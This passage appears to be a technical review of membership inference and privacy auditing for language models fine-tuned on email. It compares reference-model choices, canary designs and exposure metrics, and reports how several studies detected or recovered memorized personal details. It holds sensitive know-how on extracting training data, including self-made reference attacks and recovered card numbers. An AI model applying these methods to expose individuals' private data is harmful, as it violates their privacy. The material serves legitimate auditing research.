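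The base model works well as a reference for this kind of comparison. Every target is compared with the same unmodified GPT-2, so an email to which GPT-2 assigns an unusually low likelihood gets the same adjustment each time. Some error can remain, because one method may teach the target more about Enron's general style than another. But the gap between 81.6% and 19.2% is too large for a slightly unsuitable reference to explain.

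### Reading the signal at the tokens the target gets wrong

Two methods published in January 2026 keep the base-model reference but replace the plain sum over all tokens.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) present EZ-MIA (for "error zone"), which uses only tokens that were not the target model's first guess. Their reasoning is that each time a model trains on a text, the push towards the correct token is proportional to how far that token's probability falls short of 1. The push is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95, and 0.98 for one with a probability of 0.02. Training on an email should therefore leave its clearest traces where the model predicts badly, even if the correct token still doesn't become the first guess.

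The score adds up the increases and the decreases in log-probability at these positions separately, then divides the total increase by the total decrease. If fine-tuning raised the log-probabilities of some tokens by a total of 6 nats and lowered those of others by a total of 2, the score is 3. Doubling every change would leave the score at 3, so a text does not score highly just because its probabilities change a lot.

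Ilić and colleagues compared this with the plain ratio on the same models and texts, using 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members each time. Some target models were fully fine-tuned, and others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

| Texts | Target | Plain ratio, members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | EZ-MIA, same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GPT-2, full | 5.2% | 66.3% |
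| News articles (XSum) | GPT-2, full | 14.7% | 82.6% |
| Short news items (AG News) | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| Medical abstracts | DistilGPT2, full | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| Enron emails | DistilGPT2, full | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Enron emails | Qwen3 14B, LoRA | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The gain in detection almost vanishes on Enron. At a 1% false-alarm rate, where guessing would detect 1% of members, the plain ratio detected between 1.6% and 2.7% across the four models tested, and EZ-MIA between 1.7% and 3.4%. The AUC improved on all four, from 0.61–0.74 to 0.72–0.89, so the new score ranks the emails better overall but hardly helps to identify any of them with confidence. Near copies could produce this pattern. If just over a hundred of the 10,000 non-members closely resemble something in the training data, they can use up the allowed false alarms and push the threshold above most members' scores.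 The emails came from a collection made for testing spam filters, and spam is repetitive. The researchers joined consecutive texts and cut them into pieces of exactly 128 tokens, so these figures are not quite detection rates for single emails.

Two further results suggest caution with email. In a separate run on news articles of varying length, the non-members that Ilić and colleagues wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members overall. The base model also predicted these texts badly. Short emails full of company jargon fit that description. The test also weakens as the training set grows. On Wikipedia text, the AUC of EZ-MIA fell from 0.87 with 10,000 training texts to 0.72 with 250,000, and the plain ratio's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.60. Mitchell and colleagues trained on an Enron set nearly twice the size of the larger Wikipedia set.

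### Reading the signal in short windows

Chen and colleagues first examined about 10 million token-level differences from Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on synthetic textbook material. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability of tokens by an average of 0.393 nats in members and 0.331 in non-members. A few very large values can easily obscure this small gap. Most of them come from the training texts' specialist vocabulary, which the model learns to expect in both members and non-members. The clearest difference was among tokens that fine-tuning had made less probable, which lost less probability in members than in non-members.

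They address this by counting windows instead of averaging. The test slides a short window along the text and records only whether the target predicts the tokens in it better than the base model does. The score is the share of windows in which it does, averaged over ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens. A single token with a huge increase can therefore change the result only in the few windows that contain it.

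Averaged over eleven datasets, this detected 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest of thirteen older methods. None of the datasets is email, and six are synthetic. Length is again a problem. On the textbook material, detection was 13.5% with texts of 512 tokens but only 1.9% when the researchers cut them to 64 tokens, and many emails are no longer than that. (The plain ratio managed 3.7% and 0.9%.)

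The reference is essential to this method. Without it, the AUC on the textbook material fell from 0.84 to 0.57. The researchers also tested the same Pythia target with other public models as references and found that using the right base model matters more for this method than for the plain ratio.

| Reference for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia | Plain ratio, members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Window test, same rate |
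|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 3.8% | 4.4% |

An outsider who guesses wrong about which model a company started from can therefore lose half or more of the window test's power. The larger Pythia is no better a substitute than the smaller one, so the test's power depends on whether the reference is the target's actual starting point, not on how well the reference predicts text.

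Both new methods are built to detect whole texts, and they can miss a memorized personal detail. In the worked example, a six-token address contributed half the score of a 100-token email. With four-token windows, at most 9 of the 97 windows touch the address, so it can supply at most about a tenth of the votes. If the target model's top prediction is right for every token of the address, EZ-MIA counts none of them as errors and leaves the address out of its score. For an auditor who cares more about the address than the email, the plain ratio over the PII span is still the better score.

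### What a low detection rate means

In the fine-tuning study, Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that a low detection rate does not necessarily mean low memorization, because a stronger attack of another type, such as reconstruction, might uncover more. The 2026 results show that a better membership test can also uncover more. On the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, the plain ratio detected 5.2% of members and EZ-MIA detected 66.3%, with the same reference and the same false-positive rate. Someone who ran only the plain test could easily have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

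A weak test can also distort comparisons. In 2022, full fine-tuning looked nearly as safe as small adapters, at 19.2% and 15.2%. Ilić and colleagues found a much larger difference when they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which resembles adapters, on news articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, EZ-MIA detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 1.5% after LoRA. For Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

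The LoRA models may have leaked less email partly because they learned less, so it would be premature to conclude that LoRA keeps email private. Ilić and colleagues gave both methods three passes and the same learning rate, instead of comparing models that predict new text equally well. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On the textbook material, LoRA cut the window test's detection rate from 14.6% to between 1.8% and 7.4%, depending on the number of added parameters, but perplexity rose from 3.49 to between 3.77 and 3.93. The versions that leaked least also predicted text worst. Chen and colleagues cite other research indicating that LoRA is not a robust defence when the compared models are strictly equal in usefulness.

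## The view that the reference must be trained on similar data

Fine-tuning on a company's mail teaches a model how the company writes, including its project names and email address format. The model may also memorize details of specific emails. A score that compares it with the base model mixes the two effects, because the base model has learned neither. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, object that a target that has only learned its task well will then seem to have memorized texts, even ones it never trained on. They recommend a matched reference, a model trained with the same recipe on different records from the same source. Whatever both models could learn from the company's mail in general then cancels out.

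### Two addresses with the same score

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on its mail, and two of the training emails each contain a six-token address. One is a regular company address of the form firstname.lastname, and the other is an irregular private address made of a nickname and some digits. In the invented figures below, the last two columns give the likelihood-ratio score of the whole address, and the other figures are average log-probabilities per token.

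| Address | Target | Base model | Matched reference | Score against the base model | Score against the matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −1.0 | −3.5 | −1.3 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Irregular | −1.0 | −3.5 | −3.3 | 15.0 | 13.8 |

The matched reference separates the two addresses, which look equally memorized against the base model. A model trained on any large sample of the firm's mail learns the firstname.lastname pattern, so the matched reference predicts the regular address almost as well as the target does. That address is about six times as probable under the target (a difference of 1.8 nats). Other people's mail doesn't help a model predict the nickname and digits in the irregular address, which is still about a million times as probable under the target as under the matched reference.

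If the target predicts a colleague's regular address as well as the matched reference predicts the first address, the colleague's address would score about 13.2 nats against the base model, even if it appears only in held-out mail. A score of 13.2 nats therefore does not prove that the target was trained on the address.

### LiRA, a test with many matched references

Carlini and colleagues take the idea of a matched reference furthest. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) estimates how a record would score under many models that trained on it and many that did not. For one record it works as follows:

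1. Draw many random subsets of data from the target's source, half of them with the record and half without, and train a model on each. These are called shadow models.
2. Compute the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the record.
3. Convert each *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because these values follow a bell curve more closely than the probabilities or the losses do. For an email, *p* is so small that the result is practically the log-probability.
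4. Fit one Gaussian, a bell curve with its own mean and spread, to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
5. Compute the same value for the target and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

In the example, suppose the regular address has an average log-probability per token of −1.3 under shadow models trained without the email and −1.0 under those trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. At the target model's value of −1.0, the curve for models trained with the email is only about three times as high as the curve for those trained without it. For the irregular address, suppose the averages are −3.3 and −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The ratio at −1.0 is then about 39,000.

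The same shadow models can be used for every record if each record is in half of the subsets, but training them still takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most experiments and found little benefit beyond 64. With fewer than 64, there is too little data to estimate a separate spread for each record, so a single spread for all records works better. One of their small image classifiers took six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day. For large language models, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* describes training even tens of reference models as often infeasible.

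Offline LiRA needs less computation because it trains only the models without the record. It then measures how far the target's value lies above their curve. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it made at most a fifth fewer detections than full LiRA. According to Tao and Shokri, LiRA performs about as well on language models as another test, RMIA, when there are many reference models, but worse when there are few.

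Carlini and colleagues tested how similar the reference data must be by training a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 images each. When the shadow models' images came from the same collection as the target's but did not overlap with them, detection was unchanged. When they came from a different source, the true-positive rate fell at low false-positive rates, although the AUC rose, which the researchers could not explain. Guessing the target's architecture slightly wrong did little harm to detection. The reference therefore needs data from the right source, but it doesn't need any of the target's own records.

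### Target Reference Advantage, a test with one matched reference

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues manage with two models. They divide the fine-tuning records at random into halves and train one model on each, starting from the same pre-trained model and using the same settings. Each model serves as the reference for the other. They define the Target Reference Advantage (TRA) of a token as

TRAₜ = log Pr_target(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) − log Pr_reference(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

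The TRA of a span is the usual likelihood-ratio score, averaged over the span's tokens and computed with a matched reference. In the example, the TRA is 0.3 nats for the regular address and 2.3 nats for the irregular one.

TRA is closely related to LiRA, which uses many models to estimate a record's mean log-probability under models that trained on it and under models that did not. Averaged over all possible random splits and training runs, a record's TRA equals the first mean minus the second. TRA estimates this difference with one model from each group, so it is right on average but noisy, since the result depends on a single split and pair of training runs.

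The expected TRA for a whole training text equals the target's expected generalization gap, which is its loss on new texts minus its loss on its training texts. TRA is the reference's loss on the text minus the target's. The reference never trained on the text, so its expected loss on it is the same as on any new text. The halves are random and the recipe is the same, so the target has the same expected loss on new texts as the reference. If the target's expected loss is 3.2 on new texts and 2.9 on its training texts, the expected TRA is 0.3.

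Developers already track that gap, so the average over whole texts gives them no new information. TRA is more useful because it gives the corresponding figure for a single phone number.

### What increases the memorization of personal details

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used TRA, along with three scores that need no reference model, to study 6,535 student essays in which annotators had marked the PII. The curators had replaced the real details with invented ones of the same type. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models of three sizes on halves of the collection and compared the PII spans in the training half with those in 200 held-out essays. To keep a model from copying a name from earlier in the essay, they removed the text up to and including the last earlier mention.

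They report a normalized AUC, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The held-out essays contain only 48 PII spans, so chance alone can produce a normalized AUC of up to about 0.17. By Cooper and colleagues' rule for thresholds, 48 non-members are also too few to measure a false-positive rate below about 2%. The study therefore shows which conditions raise memorization on average, but not how many details an attacker could identify with near certainty.

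Memorization of PII rose from the beginning of training, while the models were still getting better at predicting new essays. With synthetic files on job applicants, where the models were trained only to produce the personal details, memorization stayed flat until validation loss reached its minimum. Most tokens in an essay are ordinary prose, and the prose determines when validation loss stops falling. By then the model has had several chances to memorize the phone number at the bottom. Stopping training at the minimum still helps, because memorization kept rising until roughly ten times as many passes over the data.

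Higher learning rates also increased memorization. The smallest model memorized least at the lowest rate, even though it needed nine or ten passes to reach its best validation loss, compared with three to five at higher rates. The measured size of this effect depends on the reference. As the rate rose, the normalized AUC went from near 0 to about 0.5 for the span's probability alone, and from about 0.45 to 0.6 for TRA. A higher rate makes a model more confident in general, including a reference trained at the same rate, so TRA leaves out that part of the rise.

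Model size had no consistent effect at the best validation loss. With the same learning rate for every size, the one-billion-parameter model memorized the most PII. When its learning rate was a tenth of the smallest model's, it memorized less than that model, so a finding that large models are safer may reflect their learning rates rather than their size. Smaller training sets led to more memorization, although the smallest set of essays contained only 13 PII spans.

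### Rare secrets in an easy collection

Another experiment mixed a few unpredictable details into training data that was otherwise easy to learn. In most of the 2,000 training examples, the model had to copy an applicant's contact details out of a file. In 1% to 10% of them, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could only memorize it. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the favourite-number examples alone.

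At a share of 1%, the models memorized the numbers far more thoroughly in the mixture than alone, but at 5% and 10% there was little difference. When the model trained on the numbers alone, validation loss stopped improving after one pass, because nothing it learned about one number helped it predict another. In the mixture, the easy examples kept validation loss falling for about ten passes, and each pass was another chance to memorize the 20 numbers. A developer who followed the usual rule of stopping at the lowest validation loss would have stopped too late to prevent this memorization.

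The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three runs of the smallest model, the numbers were 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times as probable under the target as under the reference. The effect may also be limited to small models. In a related mixture with medical cases as the minority, no such effect appeared with Pythia-1B or the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which learned the easy majority within one or two passes. The result is a reason to check rare details directly, but it doesn't show that a large model fine-tuned on a firm's mail will memorize them this strongly.

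### Which reference works best in training

Because TRA is easy to compute during training, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use it as a penalty, which they call TRAP. The penalty raises the training loss in proportion to how far each token's TRA exceeds a threshold, usually zero. The method needs no list of sensitive tokens. On the essays with Pythia-1B, one TRAP setting lowered the highest normalized AUC among the four scores to 0.21, with a loss of 2.68 on new essays. LoRA reached 0.27 at the same loss, a difference too small to matter with 48 held-out spans. Differential privacy with ε = 8 reached 0.20, but the loss rose to 2.94.

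They then tried other references in the penalty:

- A matched reference, trained in advance and then left unchanged, gave the best results.
- When two models trained side by side, each under the penalty and each using the other as its reference, the normalized AUC of the smallest model fell only from 0.71 to 0.46. Both models could memorize while the gap between them stayed small.
- The base model did worst. The penalty fell on everything fine-tuning taught, so the model predicted new essays less well and still memorized nearly as much PII as without a penalty. A larger base model helped only a little.

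This supports the objection to base-model references only indirectly. The penalty acts on raw scores, which include the full general effect of learning to write essays. In a membership test, the researcher can raise the threshold to allow for that effect.

The results for TRAP also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who trains shadow models. A strong penalty can overcorrect and make the training details less probable than comparable new ones. An attacker who trained shadow models with the same penalty could learn to recognize these unusually low probabilities. Another drawback of TRAP is that the released model has learned from only half of the records.

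### The two references on Enron

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on email in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on Enron emails in four ways, with and without differential privacy, and tested each model with a matched reference and with the unmodified Pythia-1B. One of the four ways, prefix tuning, leaves the model unchanged and trains artificial inputs placed before the text. The table gives the AUCs.

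| Fine-tuning | No privacy, matched reference | No privacy, base model | ε = 8, matched reference | ε = 8, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Without differential privacy, the choice of reference hardly matters, because either one separates members from non-members almost perfectly. With ε = 8, a developer who used the base model as the reference would conclude that all four versions were close to safe. With the matched reference, three of them appear much less safe.

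The two tests also use different formulas, which may explain part of the difference. The base-model test divides the target's loss by the reference's. The matched test is RMIA, devised by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, which compares a text's ratio with those of other texts from the same source and counts how many it exceeds. However, Marek and colleagues also ran RMIA with several public models as the reference, including the base model. Results at ε = 8 were then close to guessing, which suggests that the reference accounts for much of the gap. The base model was the best of these substitutes, followed by models of the same family and similar size.

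Individual figures in the table are unreliable. When the researchers tightened the privacy guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 0.1, the AUC for last-layer fine-tuning rose from 0.57 to 0.65, although stronger protection should not make members easier to find. They also joined the emails and cut them into 256-token pieces, so neither the test nor the privacy guarantee applies to single emails. The near-perfect figures without privacy are well above the 0.61 to 0.74 that Ilić and colleagues got from the plain ratio on Enron after three passes. Marek and colleagues considered up to 32 passes and used only the small part of Enron in the Pile's validation set, both of which favour memorization.

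### References that have already seen the mail

A reference can also fail because its training data already included the text being tested. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, for example, were all trained on the Pile, which includes Enron's mail. Suppose the irregular address was in an Enron email, and pre-training had already raised its log-probability from −3.5 to −1.6 per token. Fine-tuning then raises it to −1.0. The score against the base model is 3.6 nats instead of 15, although the address is just as exposed.

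A matched reference would not solve this if it started from the same base model, because it would inherit the address too. A reference with different pre-training data might, but Marek and colleagues' ranking suggests that it would be weaker in other ways. Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized in pre-training. After most kinds of fine-tuning, their models could still reproduce over 460 such passages.

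Marek and colleagues compared fine-tuning on books from the Pile's training set, which Pythia had already seen, with fine-tuning on books from its validation set. With the base model as the reference and no differential privacy, the AUC was slightly higher for the books Pythia had seen, at 0.98 compared with 0.95. With ε = 8, it was 0.55 for both. If overlap shrank the ratio enough to spoil the test, the AUC should have been lower for the books Pythia had seen.

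These results don't rule out a smaller ratio. If the non-members also came from the pre-training data, their scores shrank too, and the ranking could stay the same. But a smaller ratio would mislead an auditor who compared Enron emails that the base model had seen with new emails that it had not, or who read the raw score as a measure of exposure.

The results did depend on how closely the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. At ε = 8, the average AUC with a matched reference was 0.78 for text from the Pile's sources and 0.73 for German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues, which differ from the Pile. The AUC was almost the same for books in Pythia's pre-training data (0.76) as for books outside it (0.77). The difference between 0.78 and 0.73 is modest given how much single results vary. Still, these results mean that a firm can't assume its emails are safe merely because those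 exact emails were never online.

Marek and colleagues propose that auditors state which of these situations they are testing. The base model is a sensible reference when an auditor knows that a text was in the pre-training data and asks whether it was also in the fine-tuning data. If the text was in both datasets or in neither, the base model may have been trained on it, and subtracting the base model's log-probability removes part of the evidence.

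Repetition in email can also contaminate a matched reference. TRA assumes that each secret occurs in only one half of the data. If the emails are split at random, an address that appears in ten of them has a 1 in 512 chance of landing entirely in one half. When it lands in both halves, both models train on it and give it a high probability, so the score is low even though the target may reveal the address to anyone. Splitting the mail by address or by thread instead of by message would reduce this problem.

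### When the reference data is less similar

An attacker outside the firm usually has no comparable mail on which to train a reference. Fu, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the reference's training data in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*. The two-model ratio had an AUC of about 0.94 when the reference was trained on data from the same source as the target's, compared with about 0.71 for data from the same general field and 0.66 for unrelated data. A method without a reference model had an AUC of 0.61.

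The proposed remedy, SPV-MIA, gets its reference data from the target itself. The attacker takes short pieces of public text, has the target continue each one, and fine-tunes the public base model on the results. If the target has learned the firm's writing style, its output should resemble the firm's mail. The attacker then compares the tested text's neighbourhood score under the target with its score under the fine-tuned model. The score uses reworded variants of the text, which the attacker makes by masking 15% of the words and having another model fill the gaps.

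The table gives AUCs averaged over four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Wikipedia | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Ratio, base model as reference | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Ratio, reference fine-tuned on public text from the same field | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SPV-MIA | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain comes from the self-made reference. With LLaMA on Wikipedia text, the full method had an AUC of 0.95. Removing the reworded variants lowered it to 0.91, while removing the reference lowered it to 0.65. The attacker doesn't need much material. Using 1,000 generated texts instead of 10,000 cut the AUC by only about a tenth, and starting from unrelated public text lowered it only slightly.

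None of these datasets is email. Fu and colleagues also compare the methods by AUC, so the table doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify at a low false-positive rate. On email, the method could also lower the scores of the messages that the target leaks most easily. If the target reproduces a training email word for word, that email goes into the reference's training data, and the reference may memorize it too.

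### The reply in favour of the base model

Researchers who use the base model as the reference can reply that a threshold set from held-out mail already allows for what the target learned about the firm's mail in general. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They point out that raising the threshold by some amount has the same effect as raising the reference's log-probabilities by that amount.

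But a single threshold corrects every text by the same amount. In the two-address example, learning the firm's habits adds 13.2 nats to the regular address and 1.2 to the irregular one. If the held-out mail contains many regular addresses, the threshold may be 16 nats, and the test will miss the memorized private address, which scores 15. The objection is right about such missed leaks, which are the more serious error for someone checking whether a model is safe to release.

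Sorting the addresses by kind first would be a partial remedy. Held-out irregular addresses would score around 1.2 nats, so their threshold might be set at 5, which the private address would easily exceed. This needs no second fine-tuned model, but a false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out addresses of each kind. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* applies a similar idea to images. It compares each image with its most similar held-out images using only the target model, and recovers much of the advantage of reference models. The comparison images must not be too similar, because a near copy of a training image also gets a member-like score. Quoted replies and forwarded messages would cause the same problem in email.

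The other part of the reply is that an attacker may not have similar data. Fu and colleagues call it almost unrealistic for an outsider to obtain data from the same source as a private fine-tuning set. If a firm wants to know what a stranger could infer, a test that uses the public base model as the reference is closer to the threat than one that uses a reference trained on half of the firm's mail. Self-made references weaken this argument, and so do attackers who already have matched data, such as a former employee who kept an old mailbox.

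The firm itself has plenty of matched data, but a model for release normally trains on nearly all the mail, which leaves little for a reference. The firm also can't use the reference's training emails to set the threshold, because the reference may have memorized them, which would make their scores too low. It can instead train two trial models on separate halves of the mail and test those. Since smaller training sets lead to more memorization, the trial models will probably leak somewhat more than the released model.

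## The view that only planted text gives a sound figure

Whichever reference a researcher picks, the threshold comes from emails that the target did not train on, and the false-positive rate is reliable only if those emails are comparable to the training emails. If they are newer or come from another department, the target may score them differently for reasons unrelated to training. Some researchers therefore write artificial texts, called canaries, plant a random half in the training data and withhold the rest. The two halves differ only by chance, so a clear difference in their scores must come from training.

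### Two false-positive rates

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the strongest version of this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They consider an outsider, such as a newspaper, who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on a particular text. The false-positive rate that matters to the judge is the chance of a false accusation. To measure it, the newspaper would have to retrain the company's model many times without the text and count how often the test still flagged it. The newspaper can't do this because it has neither the training data nor the money.

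The newspaper can only measure how many other texts the test flags under the one model that exists. That rate can be far from the rate at which the test would flag the text in question across models trained without it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without a certain text have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags a comparison text, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but for the text in question it is 50%. An email quoted in a reply could behave like this, because a model trained on the reply would predict the original email well.

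Better comparison texts don't fully solve the problem, even if they avoid the flaws of many benchmarks built from found text. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the novels' text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it, because the novels' publication led to so much coverage of him on Wikipedia.

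Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. The tests can therefore identify a group of similar records that a model has memorized, but not which of them it trained on. An accused company could use this to discredit an auditor. The problem is acute in email because it contains many threads and near copies.

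Zhang and colleagues make an exception for developers who control the training and can hold out records at random. A firm that withholds a random sample of its own mail gets a valid average false-positive rate, so the claim that only planted text gives a sound figure is too strong in this case. Canaries still have an advantage over withheld emails, which may have near copies in the training data, because the firm plants every copy of a canary itself.

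### Ranking a random secret

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose drawing a secret at random, before training, from a known set of equally likely alternatives. For example, a news site might add a random nine-digit number to each article. After the model comes out, the site computes the model's loss on each of the *N* numbers it could have drawn. If the true number is among the *k* with the lowest loss, the site concludes that the model trained on it.

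The false-positive rate of this test is at most *k*/*N*. A model that had no contact with the secret would be the same whichever number the site drew, and at most *k* of the *N* numbers can be among that model's *k* best. This bound holds regardless of how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data.

Planted text gives a sound figure only if the secret is drawn uniformly at random and has no influence on the rest of the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code probably meets the second condition, because nobody will read or quote it. A memorable phrase in an email might not, because people could quote it elsewhere.

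### Exposure

The ranking idea comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, who put the rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit secret has a million possible values, so its exposure is at most 19.9, which it reaches at rank 1. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's order.

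Exposure also converts directly into a false-positive rate. A random secret that the model never saw is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that its exposure is at least *e* is about 2⁻ᵉ. For example, it has an exposure of 1 or more half the time and of 10 or more about once in 1,000 draws. The calculation uses no reference model, since even an ideal one would add nothing for random digits.

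When there are too many candidates to score, Carlini and colleagues score a sample and fit a skewed bell curve to the results. The resulting estimate can exceed the true maximum.

The researchers used the method on Google's Smart Compose, which trains on the emails of millions of users. They inserted each canary, a short sequence of random words, between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorization. Even canaries inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the researchers' search method to recover the words.

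To check that memorization wasn't limited to planted text, Carlini and colleagues also looked at secrets that Enron employees had typed themselves. They removed attachments, quoted text, automatic messages and emails to the whole company. Then, for each employee who had sent at least one secret, they trained a separate small model that predicted one character at a time. The results cover ten secrets from six people.

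| Secret | Estimated exposures | Highest possible exposure | Recovered from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 10, 13, 13, 16, 22, 32 | 29.9 | the one at 32 |
| Credit card numbers | 29, 36, 48, 52 | 53.2 | those at 48 and 52 |

Recovering the three numbers took a few hours of computing. The other seven still ranked far higher than chance would predict, since an exposure of 10 puts a number in the top thousandth of all candidates. The exact false-positive rate doesn't apply to them, though, because these numbers weren't drawn uniformly. The first three digits of a social security number then depended on where the government had issued it. Each model also trained repeatedly on only a few megabytes of one person's mail, so the results are a poor guide to a large model trained on each email once.

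The same researchers tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and removing the sentences on which they disagreed. This method, which resembles a test with a matched reference, missed some secrets. An auditor who plants a canary knows what to look for.

### Six kinds of planted email

Mitchell and colleagues combined planted text with the likelihood-ratio score in their study of Gemma 3 12B and Enron's mail. For each kind of canary, they prepared 6,000 texts, planted a random 3,000 and withheld the rest. They repeated each planted text 1, 3, 10 or 30 times in the training data. Most of their results are for ten copies of each text, which makes canaries 6.4% of the training examples.

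They scored the first 60 tokens of each canary, using the base model as the reference. The choice of reference matters less here than in a test on found text, because planted and withheld canaries come from the same distribution, so a poor reference can't create a false difference between them.

| Design | How the researchers made the text |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | Gemma wrote an email that could have come from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002 |
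| Random | 60 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary |
| Enron | real emails set aside from the corpus, chosen because they had no near copies |
| Mixed | 30 tokens from a real email, then 30 generated by Gemma that are moderately hard to predict |
| Token pair | two tokens that each occur once in the mail, but never together, repeated 30 times |
| Template | a fixed self-introduction filled in with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number |

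The researchers proposed the synthetic emails themselves. They generated them at different temperatures. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities from which a model picks each token, which makes the text stranger. At 0.8, Gemma produced a plausible note about a late propane delivery. At 2, the email started well but turned into nonsense, and at 3 it was mostly jumbled fragments in many scripts.

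### From detection rates to μ

Mitchell and colleagues summarize the strength of a test in one number, μ, which comes from a version of differential privacy based on bell curves. Suppose the scores of withheld canaries follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of planted canaries follow the same curve shifted up by μ. Let Φ(z) be the share of the first curve that lies below z. At a threshold t,

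false-positive rate = Φ(−t)

true-positive rate = Φ(μ − t)

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both rates gives −t and μ − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

μ = Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

If a test detects 75% of planted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of withheld ones, μ is 0.674 − (−0.674), or 1.35. The researchers treat any higher value as concerning leakage. At these rates, the test flags planted canaries three times as often as withheld ones, which corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1.

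Perfect separation would make μ infinite, so the researchers add 0.5 to the number of canaries flagged in each half and 1 to the total in each half. With 3,000 canaries in each half, a perfect test then has a true-positive rate of 3,000.5/3,001 and a false-positive rate of 0.5/3,001. The corresponding values of Φ⁻¹ are 3.59 and −3.59, so μ is 7.17. This ceiling depends only on the number of canaries and rises with it.

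They calculate μ at every threshold that leaves at least 30 canaries on each side and report the largest value, so a useless test will usually get a μ slightly above zero.

### Easy to detect, hard to reconstruct

Emails generated at high temperature were the easiest canaries to detect, however many copies the researchers planted, and the strangest of them allowed perfect detection. Random tokens, though also strange, were harder to detect unless the researchers planted 30 copies.

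The ranking changed when Mitchell and colleagues tested reconstruction. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, had it produce the most likely next ten, and counted how often these came within a set number of edits (from zero to five) of the true ending. They then subtracted the number of successes on withheld canaries, whose endings the model could only guess. The emails generated at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 did best and beat every older design.

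A text can have a high score even if the model is unlikely to reproduce it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose training raises the probability of each token in an unusual canary from one in a million to one in a thousand. That adds 6.9 nats per token to the score, but the model will still almost always continue with something else. In an ordinary email, a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9 adds only 1.1 nats, yet the model will now usually reproduce it. An auditor who chose canaries for the highest μ could therefore select texts that no attacker would recover from a prompt.

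The best temperature for generating canaries also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma, with ten copies of each canary, those generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 were easiest to detect when LoRA added the fewest parameters, and those generated at 2 were easiest when it added the most. With full fine-tuning, every kind of canary above a temperature of 1, including random tokens, reached the maximum detection score. A weak result from one kind of canary may mean only that this kind doesn't suit the training method.

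### Auditing emails that the model wrote

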